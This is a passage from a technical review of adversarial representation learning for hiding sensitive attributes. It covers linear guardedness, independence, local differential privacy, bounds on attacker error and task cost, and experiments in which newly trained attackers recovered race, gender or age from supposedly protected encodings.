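The choice of score can also make a new attacker look harmless. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Chi and colleagues, 2020) uses census records of 45,222 people, 67.5% of them men. Of the men, 31.2% earned more than $50,000 a year, against 11.4% of the women. Suppose R is 1 for people who earned more than $50,000 and 0 for everyone else. Women make up 14.9% of the people with R = 1 and 38.3% of those with R = 0. "Man" is the better guess in both groups, so even the most accurate attacker is right for exactly 67.5% of people, the chance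 level. But R still carries information about sex. A linear predictor that gives people a 14.9% probability of being a woman when R = 1 and 38.3% when R = 0 has an AUC of 0.60 and a lower log-loss than one that gives everyone 32.5%.

Some published figures are open to the same doubt. Zhao and colleagues report in their appendix that one form of adversarial training cut accuracy at predicting sex from 74.1% to 66.3%, while accuracy at predicting income fell only from 85.0% to 84.8%. Always guessing "man" would score about 67.5%, so sex may be hidden, or the remaining traces may be too weak to change the majority guess. Balanced accuracy or the AUC would help distinguish these cases.

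### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor outputs b + w·R, a weighted sum of the numbers in R plus a constant. A constant predictor gives everyone the same output. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) say that R linearly guards S if no linear predictor can predict S with a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the output, meaning its curve never bends downwards. Log-loss and squared error are convex, but counting mistakes is not.

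Belrose and colleagues prove that R linearly guards S exactly when the average of R is the same in every group defined by S. Equivalently, no component of R has any covariance with S.

If every group has the same average R, no linear predictor of the sensitive attribute can do better than a constant under a convex loss. Replacing each person's output with their group's average output cannot raise the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the output at the group's average R, so when the averages match, the replacement gives everyone the same output.

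Equal averages are also necessary. Start from the best constant under log-loss, which gives everyone the probability p, the share of people with S = 1. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the averages of R in the two groups. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights w is then

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the averages differ, the slope is not zero, and a small weight in the right direction lowers the loss.

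Linear guardedness can hold even when S can be recovered exactly from the representation. Suppose half the people have S = 1, and R is a single number. R is +1 or −1 with equal probability when S = 1 and always 0 when S = 0, so both groups average 0. A logistic probe, which is a linear classifier fitted with log-loss, ends up with a weight of zero. It gives everyone a probability of 0.5 and has a log-loss of 0.693, the same as guessing. But |R| is 1 whenever S = 1 and 0 whenever S = 0. An MLP with two intermediate units can compute |R| as max(R, 0) + max(−R, 0), and so identify S without error.

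Despite the name, a linear attacker can also beat chance. In the same example, the rule "answer S = 1 if R is above 0.5" is right for everyone with S = 0 and for half of those with S = 1, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for chance. The definition permits this because it covers only convex losses.

Equal group averages don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5 either, as He and colleagues point out. Suppose R is +1 for 90% of the people with S = 1 and −9 for the other 10%, and is 0 for everyone with S = 0. Both averages are again 0, but ranking people by R places the person with S = 1 above the person with S = 0 in 90% of pairs, an AUC of 0.90. A logistic probe fitted to the same data gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. A custodian who equalises the group averages and then runs such a probe on the same records will always get 0.5, whatever else R contains. The averages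 may also differ among new people, because the custodian equalised them only in those records.

Belrose and colleagues derive the linear edit that makes the average of R equal across the groups defined by S, with the smallest mean squared change to R. If S is binary, the edit removes at most one direction, so a 4,096-dimensional representation keeps at least 4,095 directions in which nonlinear traces of S can remain.

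A recipient can recover such traces without meaning to. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes points in a plane that form four clusters, one in each quadrant. Suppose the clusters contain equal numbers of people, with S = 1 in the top-right and bottom-left clusters and S = 0 in the other two. Both groups have their average at the centre, so R linearly guards S. If a recipient then trains a linear classifier for a task with four classes, one for each quadrant, the classifier computes four weighted sums and picks the class with the highest. Its answer identifies the quadrant, which reveals S. The nonlinear step of picking the highest score is enough to undo the protection. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for a task with two classes, but only for a simplified family of linear classifiers that can output just two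 probabilities.

Ravfogel and colleagues use one measure for all these cases. For any family of predictors, they take the uncertainty about S and subtract the lowest log-loss that any predictor in the family can reach. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference is the mutual information I(R; S). For linear predictors, the difference can be zero even when I(R; S) is as large as possible, as with the +1, −1 and 0 code.

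Some methods equalise the group averages of R and of nonlinear features of R, such as its square. Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, observe that this protects only against attackers who are linear in those features. Suppose R is +1 or −1 with equal probability when S = 1. When S = 0, it is 0 for three quarters of people, +2 for an eighth and −2 for an eighth. The average of R is 0 and the average of R² is 1 in both groups, but an attacker can still recover S by checking whether R² equals 1, which is true for everyone with S = 1 and nobody with S = 0.

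### Independence

R and S are independent if every value of R is equally likely in each group:

P(R = r | S = 1) = P(R = r | S = 0) for every r

This is the same as I(R; S) = 0, which a perfect adversary would enforce, and it means no attacker can predict S from R better than chance. Anything a recipient computes from R is also protected, so the four-quadrant problem cannot arise.

Zhao and colleagues measure the distance from independence by the attacker's advantage:

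Adv = max over attackers a of | P(a(R) = 1 | S = 1) − P(a(R) = 1 | S = 0) |

The attacker's advantage, Adv, ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on how common the attribute is. The best attacker's balanced accuracy is (1 + Adv)/2. If the attacker may use any rule, the advantage is zero only when R and S are independent. The code of +1, −1 and 0 has an advantage of 1. The income flag in the census example has an advantage of 0.199, the difference between the shares of men and women who earn over $50,000.

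Making R independent of S limits what else R can contain. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that when the data has a finite number of possible values, a representation independent of S can hold at most H(X|S) of the information in X, which is the uncertainty left about X once S is known. Take an input with eight equally likely values, four with S = 1 and four with S = 0. It contains 3 bits of information, and S accounts for one of them. A representation that hides S perfectly can therefore keep at most 2 bits, and one that keeps 2.5 bits must reveal at least half a bit about S.

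Independence is in one respect stricter than secrecy requires. Belrose and colleagues note that a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. The mutual information between the two would be maximal, but no attacker with realistic computing power could use it.

In another respect, independence may not be enough, because R can be independent of S across the whole population and still reveal S among people who share a task label.

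### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy limits how far a released output can depend on any part of the input, instead of singling out one attribute. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates*, study it for people who do not trust even the statistician collecting their data. Each person's data passes through a random procedure M before anyone else sees it. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Epsilon*, give the standard definition. M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every two inputs x and x′ and every output r,

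P(M(x) = r) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) = r)

In other words, seeing the output can multiply the odds of x against x′ by at most e^ε, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. Suppose a device reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer otherwise. The report "yes" is three times as likely if the truth is yes as if it is no, so e^ε = 3 and ε = 1.10. An attacker who thought both answers equally likely can become at most 75% sure of either. One who thought "yes" had a 10% chance can raise that to 25%. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) points out that the output must be independent of the input when ε = 0, and that it may be the input itself when ε is infinite.

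This guarantee neither contains independence from S nor follows from it:

- An ordinary encoder always gives the same output for the same input. Unless it gives everyone the same output, some value of R has probability 1 for one person and 0 for another, and no finite ε satisfies the definition. Such an encoder can still hide S perfectly.
- A procedure with a finite ε limits inference about every attribute at once, including those nobody recorded. But the limit may be too loose to matter. At ε = 8, an attacker could still be right about a balanced attribute 99.97% of the time.

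Local differential privacy is also a property of the procedure, and *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) adds that the data matter only through which inputs are possible. By contrast, the same encoder's output can be independent of sex or age for the patients of one hospital but not for those of another, because these attributes may be related to the rest of the record differently in the two hospitals.

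ε describes only the worst case. Gonze and colleagues warn that two procedures with the same ε can differ greatly in how much realistic attacks recover. For example, a device that sends a blank 90% of the time and otherwise follows the 75% rule above also has an ε of 1.10, because blanks are equally likely whatever the truth. An attacker who starts with no idea of the answer is right 52.5% of the time with this device and 75% of the time with the 75% rule alone.

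### How often an attacker must be wrong

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of any attacker, for a binary attribute. Let H stand for the remaining uncertainty H(S|R), measured in bits. Let Ŝ be the attacker's guess. Then

P(Ŝ ≠ S) ≥ H / (2·log₂(6/H))

The theorem assumes that the guess depends on S only through R, so it does not cover an attacker who also has the person's name or a hospital record from elsewhere.

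The proof starts from the event that the guess is wrong. Anyone who knows the guess, and whether it is wrong, knows S. So for someone who has only the guess, the uncertainty about S is no greater than the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. If the attacker errs with probability e, that uncertainty is the binary entropy

h(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

The guess is computed from R, so it cannot contain more information about S than R does. Together these steps give H(S|R) ≤ h(e). The smallest e that satisfies this inequality is the lowest possible error rate. Zhao and colleagues then replace that value with a simpler formula that is always lower, so the published bound is weaker than the proof allows.

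| H(S\|R), in bits | Lowest error rate from h(e) | Bound in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 19.3% |
| 0.9 | 31.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 7.0% |

The top row shows a balanced attribute that R hides perfectly. Every attacker is wrong half the time, but the published formula guarantees an error rate of only 19.3%. A custodian with a good estimate of H(S|R) should use the middle column. For a rare attribute, both figures are small even when R leaks nothing, because an attacker who always answers "no" is seldom wrong.

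### What hiding costs the task

If the task label Y is more common in one group than in the other, a representation that hides S cannot serve both groups perfectly. Let Err₀ and Err₁ be the predictor's error rates for people with S = 0 and S = 1. Let D be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of Y in the two groups. It is 0 if Y is equally common in both and 1 if Y identifies S. Zhao and colleagues prove that, whenever Adv is at most D,

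Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½·(√D − √Adv)²

Here Y is binary, the predictor sees only R, and Adv is the advantage of attackers who may use any rule. A companion theorem caps the sum of the two groups' accuracies at 2 − D/3 + Adv. Both bounds tighten as Adv shrinks.

In the census data, with income as the task and sex as the attribute, D is 0.044. If R hides sex perfectly, the theorem implies that the two error rates add up to at least 0.022. The earlier paper *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) shows that they must add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels. That difference is 0.199, calculated from the unrounded census figures, so this bound is about nine times as large.

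If R is independent of sex, a predictor that uses only R flags the same share t of men and of women as high earners. In fact 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women are high earners, so its error rate is at least the distance between t and 31.2% among men, and between t and 11.4% among women. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.199 for any t. By the same reasoning, if R hides sex imperfectly, with advantage Adv, they add up to at least 0.199 − Adv. A perfect income predictor therefore needs a representation with an advantage of at least 0.199, which is exactly the advantage from knowing income alone.

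Zhao and Gordon note that the bound ignores the sizes of the groups, so the overall error rate can stay low while a minority bears most of the errors. Suppose a predictor knew everyone's true income in the census data but had to flag equal shares of men and women as high earners. If it flagged 31.2% of each, it would misjudge 19.9% of women and no men, and its overall error rate would be 6.5%. If it flagged 11.4% of each, it would misjudge only men, and its overall error rate would be 13.4%. Training that minimises the average error favours the first option, because there are fewer women in the data.

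If Y is equally common in both groups, all of these bounds are zero. Even when they are not zero, protection doesn't always add many errors, because an unprotected predictor also makes mistakes and a protected one can make different mistakes instead. For example, the income predictor of Zhao and colleagues was wrong for 15% of people without any protection.

### Why the guarantees describe an ideal encoder

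Zhao and colleagues analyse the encoder that minimises H(Y|R) − λ·H(S|R), where λ sets the weight on hiding the attribute. They assume the predictor and the attacker can be any function, and they measure losses over the whole population. A real encoder instead learns from a finite sample, against an adversary of limited size, in small steps that may end far from the best solution. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding the best solution with deep networks.

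The inequality for the attacker's errors holds for any encoder, because its proof doesn't assume that the encoder is optimal. But H must be the true value of H(S|R), which nobody knows for a trained network. A measured log-loss can only overstate that value, so a bound calculated from it is too reassuring.

To compute their guarantees in experiments, Zhao and colleagues used the log-loss of the best adversary they found, which can produce a false guarantee. On the code of +1, −1 and 0, a logistic probe has a log-loss of 1 bit. Setting H = 1 in the theorem gives a minimum error of 19.3% for every attacker, but an attacker who takes the absolute value never errs. In the experiments, the attackers' errors stayed above the computed bounds for all the methods that learn representations. But the researchers had trained those attackers themselves, so the results do not show that the bounds would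 hold against a stronger attacker.

Newer theory for autoencoders has the same gap. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give S to the decoder as a separate input and replace the adversary with a penalty on statistical dependence between R and S. They prove that if the decoder copies X perfectly and R is independent of S, then R keeps as much information about X as any representation independent of S can. The proof assumes that X combines S with a second factor that is independent of S and contains everything else worth keeping. They call this assumption idealised. It rarely holds exactly for data about people, since income, health and occupation all vary with sex and age. When they made the two factors slightly dependent in a simulation, both the hiding and the decoder's output became only slightly worse.

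Simai and colleagues also state that their theorems describe representations that meet the two conditions, and that training may not produce such representations. They checked their trained representations with dependence tests and nonlinear classifiers on held-out data. A procedure with local differential privacy needs no such check, because its ε follows from the probabilities the designer chose, however well the encoder was trained.

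## Experiments that recovered attributes after adversarial training

Adversarial training does not guarantee that an encoder hides an attribute, so researchers have to attack the trained encoder to learn what it still reveals. Elazar and Goldberg showed the need for this in 2018, when a newly trained attacker recovered race from encoded tweets that their adversary could no longer classify. They also pointed out that a recent paper on private text representations had reported only the adversary's score. Many later studies have trained a new attacker, with results ranging from near-complete protection to almost none.

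### A fresh attacker on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. The first had labels for race, and they took 166,000 tweets from it for training and 10,000 for testing. The second contained tweets by 436 people whose age and gender annotators had inferred from LinkedIn profiles, names and photographs. The encoder, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word, learned to predict either whether the emojis the researchers had deleted from a tweet were positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The researchers balanced the data so that the attribute could not be predicted from the task label.

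A network trained to predict race directly from the tweets was right 83.9% of the time. When an encoder was trained only on sentiment, with no adversary, an attacker could still identify race with 64.5% accuracy. Adding an adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy for every attribute, but never to the chance level of 50%.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, one adversary | Attacker, best variant tried |
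|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | not reported |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 53.2% |

The adversaries finished at about 50% in all four cases.

One possible explanation was that the encoder had overfitted, removing the attribute from its training tweets but not from new ones. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's own training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the attribute had survived even in tweets the adversary had trained on many times. The attacker identified race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 further tweets not used in adversarial training.

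They then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, by giving its loss more weight, and by training several adversaries at once from different random starting points. None of these changes worked for every attribute. For race and sentiment, no larger adversary beat the original. With two adversaries, race could be recovered with 57.4% accuracy, slightly worse than with one. Five adversaries did better, at 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task. Multiplying the weight by five reduced sentiment prediction to chance, yet the same weight gave the best result for age. With a 5,000-unit adversary, age could be recovered with 60.2% accuracy, slightly higher than with no adversary.

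The last column of the table also makes the results look better than they should, because it shows the lowest score from more than a dozen settings. A developer who relied on the adversary's score could not have identified the setting that produced it.

### Seven datasets and a harder attack

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) reports a similar test on faces, places, text and health records. The paper uses "overlearning" to mean that a network trained on one simple task also learns features that identify unrelated facts about the input. For each kind of data, Song and Shmatikov trained an encoder for a task, with and without an adversary. An attacker with the same design as the adversary then tried to read the sensitive attribute from the network's last hidden layer. The attacker trained on half as many labelled examples as the encoder.

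| Dataset and task | Hidden attribute | Most common answer | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary | Task accuracy, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, mortality index | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 84.3% → 80.2% |
| UTKFace, gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4% → 90.2% |
| FaceScrub, gender | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 98.8% → 97.9% |
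| Places365, indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
| Twitter, author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 76.2% → 58.0% |
| Yelp, review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% → 56.8% |
| PIPA, identity | Whether two faces come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 77.3% → 52.0% |

The adversary removed about 60% of the attacker's advantage for scene types and lowered task performance by less than a point. On PIPA, it brought the attacker within two points of random guessing, but face recognition accuracy fell by a third. On the health records, it hid almost nothing, and task performance still fell by four points.

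Song and Shmatikov also tried a variational encoder with no adversary, which gives the attribute to the decoder and penalises the information in the representation R. This hid identity and scene type much better, with the attacker scoring 10.6% and 2.3%. But on PIPA the attacker still scored 82.0%, and face recognition fell to 29.6%.

Stronger censoring did little to stop the attacker. When Song and Shmatikov raised the weight on the adversary, accuracy on the FaceScrub and Twitter tasks fell, while the attacker did only slightly worse or just as well. On UTKFace and Yelp, the attacker improved as the weight rose. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary dominated training and made censoring counterproductive. Because their encoder was trained on a reversed gradient, a heavier weight may also have pushed it towards the swapped labels that Pittaluga and colleagues described.

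For the variational encoder, increasing the penalty on information about the attribute left the attacker's accuracy unchanged on three datasets, because the reconstruction term outweighed the others and R kept much of the information in X.

Song and Shmatikov also tested an attribute that an adversary could not have learned from the training data. They trained gender classifiers, without censoring, on faces of a single race, so an adversary would have had nothing to predict and could have given the encoder no useful signal. They then computed representations for faces of four races and trained an attacker to tell the races apart. The attacker's accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, depending on which race the classifier had trained on. It was 62.2% when the classifier had trained on all the races, and guessing gave 42.5%. The features learned for gender therefore also separated races that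 the encoder had never seen.

They also designed a more elaborate attack for censored representations. It raised the attacker's accuracy on all six datasets, though by only about half a point on the health records. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 19.7% for types of scene and from 53.3% to 59.4% for race, close to the 62.2% available without censoring. For identity it rose from 30.2% to 40.4%, more than the ordinary attacker had achieved on the uncensored representation. The ordinary attacker must therefore have missed information even in the uncensored representation, so every figure in the table is a minimum. The new attack gained less against the variational encoder, adding one point for race and under one for types of scene.

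Song and Shmatikov conclude that some tasks may be impossible to learn without also learning sensitive attributes. For example, there may be no features that reveal the gender of a face but not its race or identity. Their experiments support this but don't prove it, because the networks were small, the face images were 50 by 50 pixels, and the main comparison used one adversary weight for every dataset. The adversary's success with types of scene also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the data.

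### Recovery from newer encoders

An autoencoder that hides gender in one kind of embedding may fail to hide it in a newer one. *Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics* tested an autoencoder that closely followed that of Noé and colleagues, which had hidden sex well in x-vectors, an older kind of embedding. When the version without noise was applied to the newer ECAPA-TDNN embeddings, gender could still be predicted with an AUC of 0.9845, compared with almost 1 for the original vectors, so the adversary had achieved very little. The equal error rate for recognising speakers rose only to 1.86%, which suggests that the decoder had reproduced the vectors faithfully, including the information about gender. The researchers attribute the result to the newer embeddings representing speakers more richly.

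Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained networks to estimate a mouse's age from its gene activity. They wanted the predictions to stay accurate in other laboratories, so they trained an adversary to identify the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates to the encoder. Training appeared to succeed, because the adversary's loss rose and levelled off and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes.

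A logistic regression trained afterwards on the representations still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Recovery mostly fell as the researchers raised the adversary's weight, though not steadily, and the attributes remained detectable. The adversary failed to remove this information even though it was a multilayer network with a separate branch for each attribute and could have represented anything a logistic regression can.

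In the language-model study introduced earlier, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to summarise hospital stays. They used gradient reversal with an adversary that predicted recorded race from a single internal vector, the one for the last token (word fragment) of the prompt. They also tested a pooled vector, the average over all the prompt's tokens, which resembles the embeddings that search systems store.

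A linear attacker identified race from the last-token vector with 23.0% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 20.3% after adversarial fine-tuning, where chance was 20%. Its accuracy on the pooled vector was still about 32%. In a separate experiment on gender, where chance was 50%, adversarial fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the last-token vector from 76.9% to 70.0%, still well above chance. Accuracy on the pooled vector fell only from 99.7% to 99.5%, so anyone with that vector could identify nearly every patient's recorded gender. When Liu and colleagues attached a stronger adversary directly to the pooled vector, the lowest accuracy they reached for race was 30.8%.

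The success with race on the last-token vector is also less certain than it looks. Little race information was readable there even before adversarial training, and the attacker's accuracy on the same version of the model was 22.3% on the separate set of 2,500 records that the researchers had used to choose that version. Some of the drop to 20.3% may therefore be sampling noise. Continuing the same training from 1,200 steps to 2,000 raised accuracy back to 22.7%. With the heaviest adversary weight, the attacker's accuracy was 22.8% at the end of training, and the summaries' overlap with the reference text fell by half.

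### Where adversarial training reduced leakage

Attackers usually did worse after adversarial training, and in some systems they did much worse with little loss in performance on the main task. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) added an adversary to a variational autoencoder that recommends films or music. The input X is the list of items a person has chosen, R is a compressed version of it, and the decoder's output ranks items the person may like. The film data covered 6,040 users and the music data 19,972. Most users were men, so the researchers repeated women's records in training to balance the groups.

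| | Attacker's balanced accuracy for gender, plain autoencoder | With adversary | Ranking quality, plain autoencoder | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 70.7% | 57.2% | 0.621 | 0.593 |
| Music | 71.7% | 60.9% | 0.211 | 0.206 |

Ranking quality was measured with NDCG, a score that rewards placing relevant items near the top of the list. Most of the drop in NDCG came from the choice of when to stop training. Ganhör and colleagues kept the adversarial version with the lowest adversary score, which usually came at the end of training, when even the plain autoencoder's NDCG had fallen from its peak. The plain autoencoder from the last round scored 0.591 on films and 0.206 on music, no better than the adversarial one.

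The attacker could still predict gender with better than 50% accuracy, the chance level. At each adversary weight the researchers tried, it predicted gender more accurately than the adversary did, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. If the researchers had chosen a version of the model by a newly trained attacker's score instead of the adversary's, they might have found one that protected gender better or gave better recommendations.

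Zhao and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, adversarial training gave the best trade-off between hiding an attribute and keeping the task accurate. However, their use of plain accuracy on the census data leaves some doubt about this finding.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed comparison with simpler defences in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained image classifiers to recognise objects in one dataset, COCO, and actions in another, imSitu. Their attacker tried to guess the gender of the people pictured from the classifier's output scores, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. An adversary on the last convolutional layer lowered the attacker's accuracy from 70.5% to 64.9% on COCO and from 76.9% to 62.7% on imSitu. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels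 it finds, fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points.

Wang and colleagues also tried blacking out everything inside a box around each person. This brought the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender to 64.0% on COCO and 63.1% on imSitu, about the same as with adversarial training, but the F1 score fell by 12 and 17 points, a much larger loss than adversarial training caused. Adding random noise to the representation also gave a worse trade-off between hiding gender and preserving F1 than adversarial training did.

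### Attackers who see only the model's output

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker saw only the scores computed from the hidden representation R, not R itself. A company that keeps its model private and sells predictions would face this kind of attacker, who is easier to defend against because a prediction contains far less information than R.

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, argue that methods designed for fairness also protect attributes in this setting. They tested two methods. One trains the model to prevent an adversary from inferring race or sex from its predictions. The other combines several classifiers so that together they meet a fairness rule. The data covered income, reoffending, use of medical care and photographs of faces. They report that both methods defend against attribute inference, with no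 loss beyond the accuracy already given up for fairness.

This can work because the best attacker's balanced accuracy is (1 + Adv)/2. If the model only answers yes or no, Adv is the difference between the groups' rates of "yes". For example, when a lender approves 40% of men and 30% of women, an attacker who sees only the decisions can infer sex with at most 55% balanced accuracy. If the rates are equal, the attacker can only guess. Equal approval rates are not enough when the model releases probabilities, because the whole distribution of scores has to match across the groups.

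The choice of fairness rule also affects how well an attacker can guess the sensitive attribute. Equalized odds requires each group to have the same true positive and false positive rates, so a perfect predictor always satisfies it. But a perfect income predictor on the census data would have an advantage of 0.199, which would let an attacker guess the attribute with a balanced accuracy of 59.9%.

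Aalmoes and colleagues correct a flaw in earlier attacks, which used a probability cut-off of one half. In the face photographs, 96% of people are white, so an attacker using that cut-off almost always predicts "white". Its balanced accuracy is then near 50% even if its scores rank people well, which makes the model look private. They instead choose the cut-off from the attacker's own labelled data, balancing true and false positives.

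*Dikaios* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reached a more cautious conclusion. It audited two fairness methods with an attack of this kind and found that their effect on attribute inference varied greatly with the proportions of the groups in the data. The paper calls the effect unpredictable. Both results are consistent with the formula, because equal rates protect people only to the extent that they carry over from the training data to new people, and a small group provides few training examples for equalising them.

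### What separates the successes from the failures

A weak attacker can make an encoder look safe. Xie and colleagues had tested representations of the same health records with a logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary used to train the encoder. Song and Shmatikov used an attacker with the same design as the adversary and recovered age far more accurately. Making the attacker bigger helps only up to a point. On the output scores for COCO, the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' attacker ranged only from 68.8% with one layer to 71.0% with two, and was 70.5% with four. Sometimes a simpler attacker does better. On one version of the pooled language-model vector, Liu and colleagues' linear attacker identified race with 32.2% accuracy, compared with 27.0% for their MLP. A custodian should therefore try several kinds of attacker and report the highest accuracy.

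The attacker's training data can matter as much as its design. The attacker in the voice study was trained only on unprotected vectors, yet it still reached an AUC of 0.9845 on protected ones, which is convincing evidence that the protection failed. A low AUC from the same attacker would be much weaker evidence that the protection worked, because an autoencoder can move the groups across an old classifier's dividing line without mixing them. The study's low AUCs for its noise-adding version come from an attacker trained in the same way, so they need confirmation from one adapted to the protection.

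Aalmoes and colleagues assumed that the attacker's labelled records come from the same population as the model's training data, which they call a strong assumption that favours the attacker. The assumption is sensible for a safety test, because someone with access to a public encoder and labelled records of similar patients could nearly meet it.

An adversary protects the layer it reads and anything computed from that layer alone, but earlier layers may still reveal the attribute. Song and Shmatikov showed this with FaceScrub by placing the adversary at different depths in a network that recognised gender, then retraining the network to identify people. With a moderately weighted adversary on the last hidden layer, a model built on an earlier layer identified people up to 7.4 percentage points more accurately than one trained from scratch on the same small set of examples. Placing the adversary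 on an early layer blocked this reuse but made the network worse at recognising gender. At full weight on the first layer, gender accuracy dropped by 45 percentage points, to about the level of guessing.

Wang and colleagues found that the adversary worked best close to the output that their attacker read. On imSitu, the attacker's accuracy was 71.3% when the adversary was applied to the image, 72.4% when it was applied to the second-to-last convolutional block, and 62.7% when it was applied to the last block. Protection is similarly limited for the language model's pooled vector, which averages the vectors of every token, so cleaning only the last token's vector barely changes it. A custodian therefore has to test the exact numbers it will release, whether these are R itself, the decoder's output or an average over many positions.

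When the sensitive attribute is linked to the task, a representation that is useful for the task has to leak some information about the attribute. In FaceScrub, each person has one gender label, so a representation that predicts gender perfectly also cuts the list of possible people by about half. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit in text. A classifier identified patients' race with 29.9% accuracy from the summaries their model wrote and 29.8% from the reference summaries in the hospital's records. A faithful summary apparently contains that much information about race, even though both kinds rarely mention it.

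Wang and colleagues found that an attacker could guess gender from the correct labels alone, with 67.7% accuracy for the object labels in COCO and 68.3% for the action labels in imSitu. If a model made only random mistakes and had the same F1 score as the adversarially trained one, the attacker's accuracy would be 60.4% and 56.0%. With the adversarially trained models, it was 4.6 and 6.6 points higher than that, compared with 9.9 and 20.5 points for models without an adversary.

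A model can leak gender even when its data is balanced. Wang and colleagues selected images from imSitu so that each action appeared about equally often with men and women. Gender could then be predicted from the correct labels only 54.0% of the time, but from the trained model's output 74.8% of the time. Adding an adversary lowered the figure for the model's output to 57.5%.

A stronger link between the attribute and the label during training can also make the attribute harder to remove from the representation itself. Elazar and Goldberg built a second set of tweets in which one racial group had written most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, so sentiment gave no clue to race. When the encoder was trained against one adversary, the attacker identified race with 60.6% accuracy, up from 56.0% when the encoder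 had learned from balanced data. Using five adversaries lowered this only to 58.6%, and enlarging a single adversary raised it to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

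## Why protection can differ from one group to another

Researchers usually report an attacker's average success at recovering an attribute across everyone in the test. An attacker who does slightly better than guessing on every person can have the same average as one who knows the answer for a few people and guesses for the rest. Ekstrand, Joshaghani and Mehrpouyan (2018) observe in *Privacy for All* that the privacy literature seldom considers whether a scheme protects everyone equally. They call protection fair if the probability of failure and the expected risk are both statistically independent of membership in a protected class, such as a race or a religion. The expected risk includes the harm a failure causes, because a scheme that fails equally often for everyone can still do more damage to people who have more to lose.

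In 2014, Chris Whong obtained a set of New York taxi logs through a freedom of information request. Another analyst combined the logs with the city's public list of drivers' names and licence numbers and identified four drivers who were rarely active during Muslim prayer hours. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how one release can reveal religion for some people and not for others.

Differential privacy limits every person's loss by the same ε, but it can still protect some groups better than others. Ekstrand and colleagues accept the equal guarantee "on its face" but warn that subtler failures may remain. One reason is that ε is only an upper limit. Suppose a device releases one yes-or-no field from each record and reports the truth with probability 0.75. Among people over 65 the field always equals S, and among younger people it is unrelated to S. Everyone has the same ε of 1.10, but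 if both values of S are equally common in each group, an attacker can guess S correctly for 75% of the older people and only 50% of the younger ones. *Privacy for All* (2020), which shares its main title with Ekstrand and colleagues' paper, calls such a gap vulnerability disparity and studies it for membership attacks, which detect whether a person's record was in a model's training data.

### Protection within one group

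The advantage of the best attacker, which describes a whole population, can also describe a single group g:

Adv(g) = max over attackers a of | P(a(R) = 1 | S = 1, G = g) − P(a(R) = 1 | S = 0, G = g) |

As with a whole population, the best balanced accuracy an attacker can reach within group g is (1 + Adv(g))/2. Protection is even when Adv(g) is the same in every group. For a particular attacker, the corresponding measure is its score within the group minus the group's own chance level. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measures membership attacks in a similar way, reporting the difference between the attacker's highest and lowest balanced accuracy across subgroups.

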